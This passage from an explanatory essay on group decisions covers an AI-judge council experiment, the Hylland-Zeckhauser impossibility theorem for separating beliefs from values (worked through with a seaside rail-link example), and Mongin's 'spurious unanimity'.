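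More disagreement doesn't necessarily mean that the judges represent different values more accurately, though. Three of the seven judges had the same instruction, to prioritise security, and still behaved differently. One consistently favoured established methods, while another often argued about performance instead, so some of the variety came from quirks of the models rather than from values. Sela had a stronger model check whether each judge's reasoning fitted its assigned perspective, and found that both sides reasoned faithfully in only about half of the expected value conflicts. In an earlier design, judges who read one another's criticisms moved to whichever option nobody had criticised.

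No citizens took part, so the results don't show whether the council represented anyone's views. When a policy's effects can be quantified, a table of weights is a more reliable display because anyone can recalculate it. An AI debate may be more useful beforehand, for finding considerations the table would otherwise omit.

### The limit on separating beliefs and values

Denver's formula and futarchy both give a group one set of beliefs and one set of values, and then combine them. In 1979 Aanund Hylland and Richard Zeckhauser proved that no procedure of this kind can meet all of the following conditions:

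- It works whatever probabilities and values the members have.
- The group ranks policies by expected value, using one set of probabilities and one set of values.
- The group's probabilities depend only on the members' probabilities, and its values only on the members' values.
- If every member prefers one policy to another, so does the group.
- No member is a dictator, whose preferences always prevail.

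Suppose a seaside town is considering a rail link. Ines would like more visitors and thinks there is an 80 per cent chance that the link will bring them. Karl would like fewer. He thinks there is an 80 per cent chance that the trains will carry holidaymakers past the town to a bigger resort. Each of them gains 10 points if visitor numbers go the way they want and loses 10 if they don't, and the link costs each of them 1 point in tax. Both have the same expected gain:

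0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 10 − 1 = 5

Ines and Karl both want the link. Suppose the town averages their beliefs and values separately. The average probability of more visitors is 50 per cent. The average value of more visitors is zero, because Ines's 10 points cancel Karl's −10, and their values for fewer visitors also cancel. Only the tax remains, so the link scores −1 and the town rejects a policy they both support.

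Giving one person more influence doesn't solve the problem. If Ines has four-fifths of the weight on both questions, the probability of more visitors becomes 68 per cent and their value becomes 6 points. The link then scores 0.68 × 6 − 0.32 × 6 − 1, or about 1.2, and the town builds it. But if the tax rose to 5 points, the score would fall to about −2.8 and the town would reject the link, even though Ines and Karl would each still expect to gain 1 point. However they divide the weight, some tax just below 6 points will cause the same failure, unless one of them decides both questions alone. Hylland and Zeckhauser's theorem covers every procedure that separates beliefs from values, including those that don't use averages.

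The town could avoid this by voting on the link directly, since Ines and Karl would both vote yes, but then it would no longer be separating facts from values. Conditional advice avoids the theorem only because it leaves the final choice to someone else. The conflict also disappears if everyone accepts the same forecast, because averaging people's values then always respects a unanimous preference. A forecaster that everyone trusted would make separation much easier, but people who voice value disagreements as doubts about the forecast make that trust harder to achieve.

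### Agreement for opposite reasons

The French philosopher and economist Philippe Mongin called agreement like Ines and Karl's "spurious unanimity". They agree about the link only because they disagree about both its effects and its merits, and the two differences cancel out. Economists usually assume that society should adopt any preference that all its members share. Mongin objected that this rule doesn't distinguish between people who agree for the same reasons and people who agree for different ones. If he is right, it isn't always a flaw in a procedure that it sometimes overrules a unanimous preference.

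Ines and Karl's agreement is fragile. Visitor numbers can't both rise and fall, so either Ines or Karl will be disappointed. If an AI convinced them both that the chance of more visitors was 80 per cent, Karl would expect to lose 7 points and would oppose the link. At 50 per cent, each would expect to lose 1 point, and both would switch from supporting the link to opposing it.

In 2004, Itzhak Gilboa, Dov Samet and David Schmeidler proposed a narrower rule that requires society to follow a unanimous preference only when people agree on the probabilities involved. They proved that a group can obey this rule without a dictator by averaging its members' beliefs and values separately. Under their rule, the town could reject the link.

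There is still a case for building the link. Neither Ines nor Karl has asked to be protected from their own mistake, and an official who blocked it would be overruling everyone affected based on a probability that neither Ines nor Karl believes. Members of many political coalitions also support the same law for different reasons, and refusing to count their agreement would make it hard to pass anything.

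But those reasons don't always conflict. If Ines wanted the link for the visitors it would bring and Karl wanted it to reach a hospital, both could be right. They could agree on every forecast and still both want the link, so the town would have no reason to discount their support. Agreement that depends on somebody being wrong deserves less respect, especially when the town can find out who is wrong before it spends the money.

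The town might run a cheap bus service along the route for a summer and count the visitors. If the result left real doubt, the town would have little basis for overruling two people who wanted to go ahead. If the trial clearly showed that visitors would come, Karl would change sides, and the town would have to decide how many visitors it wanted.
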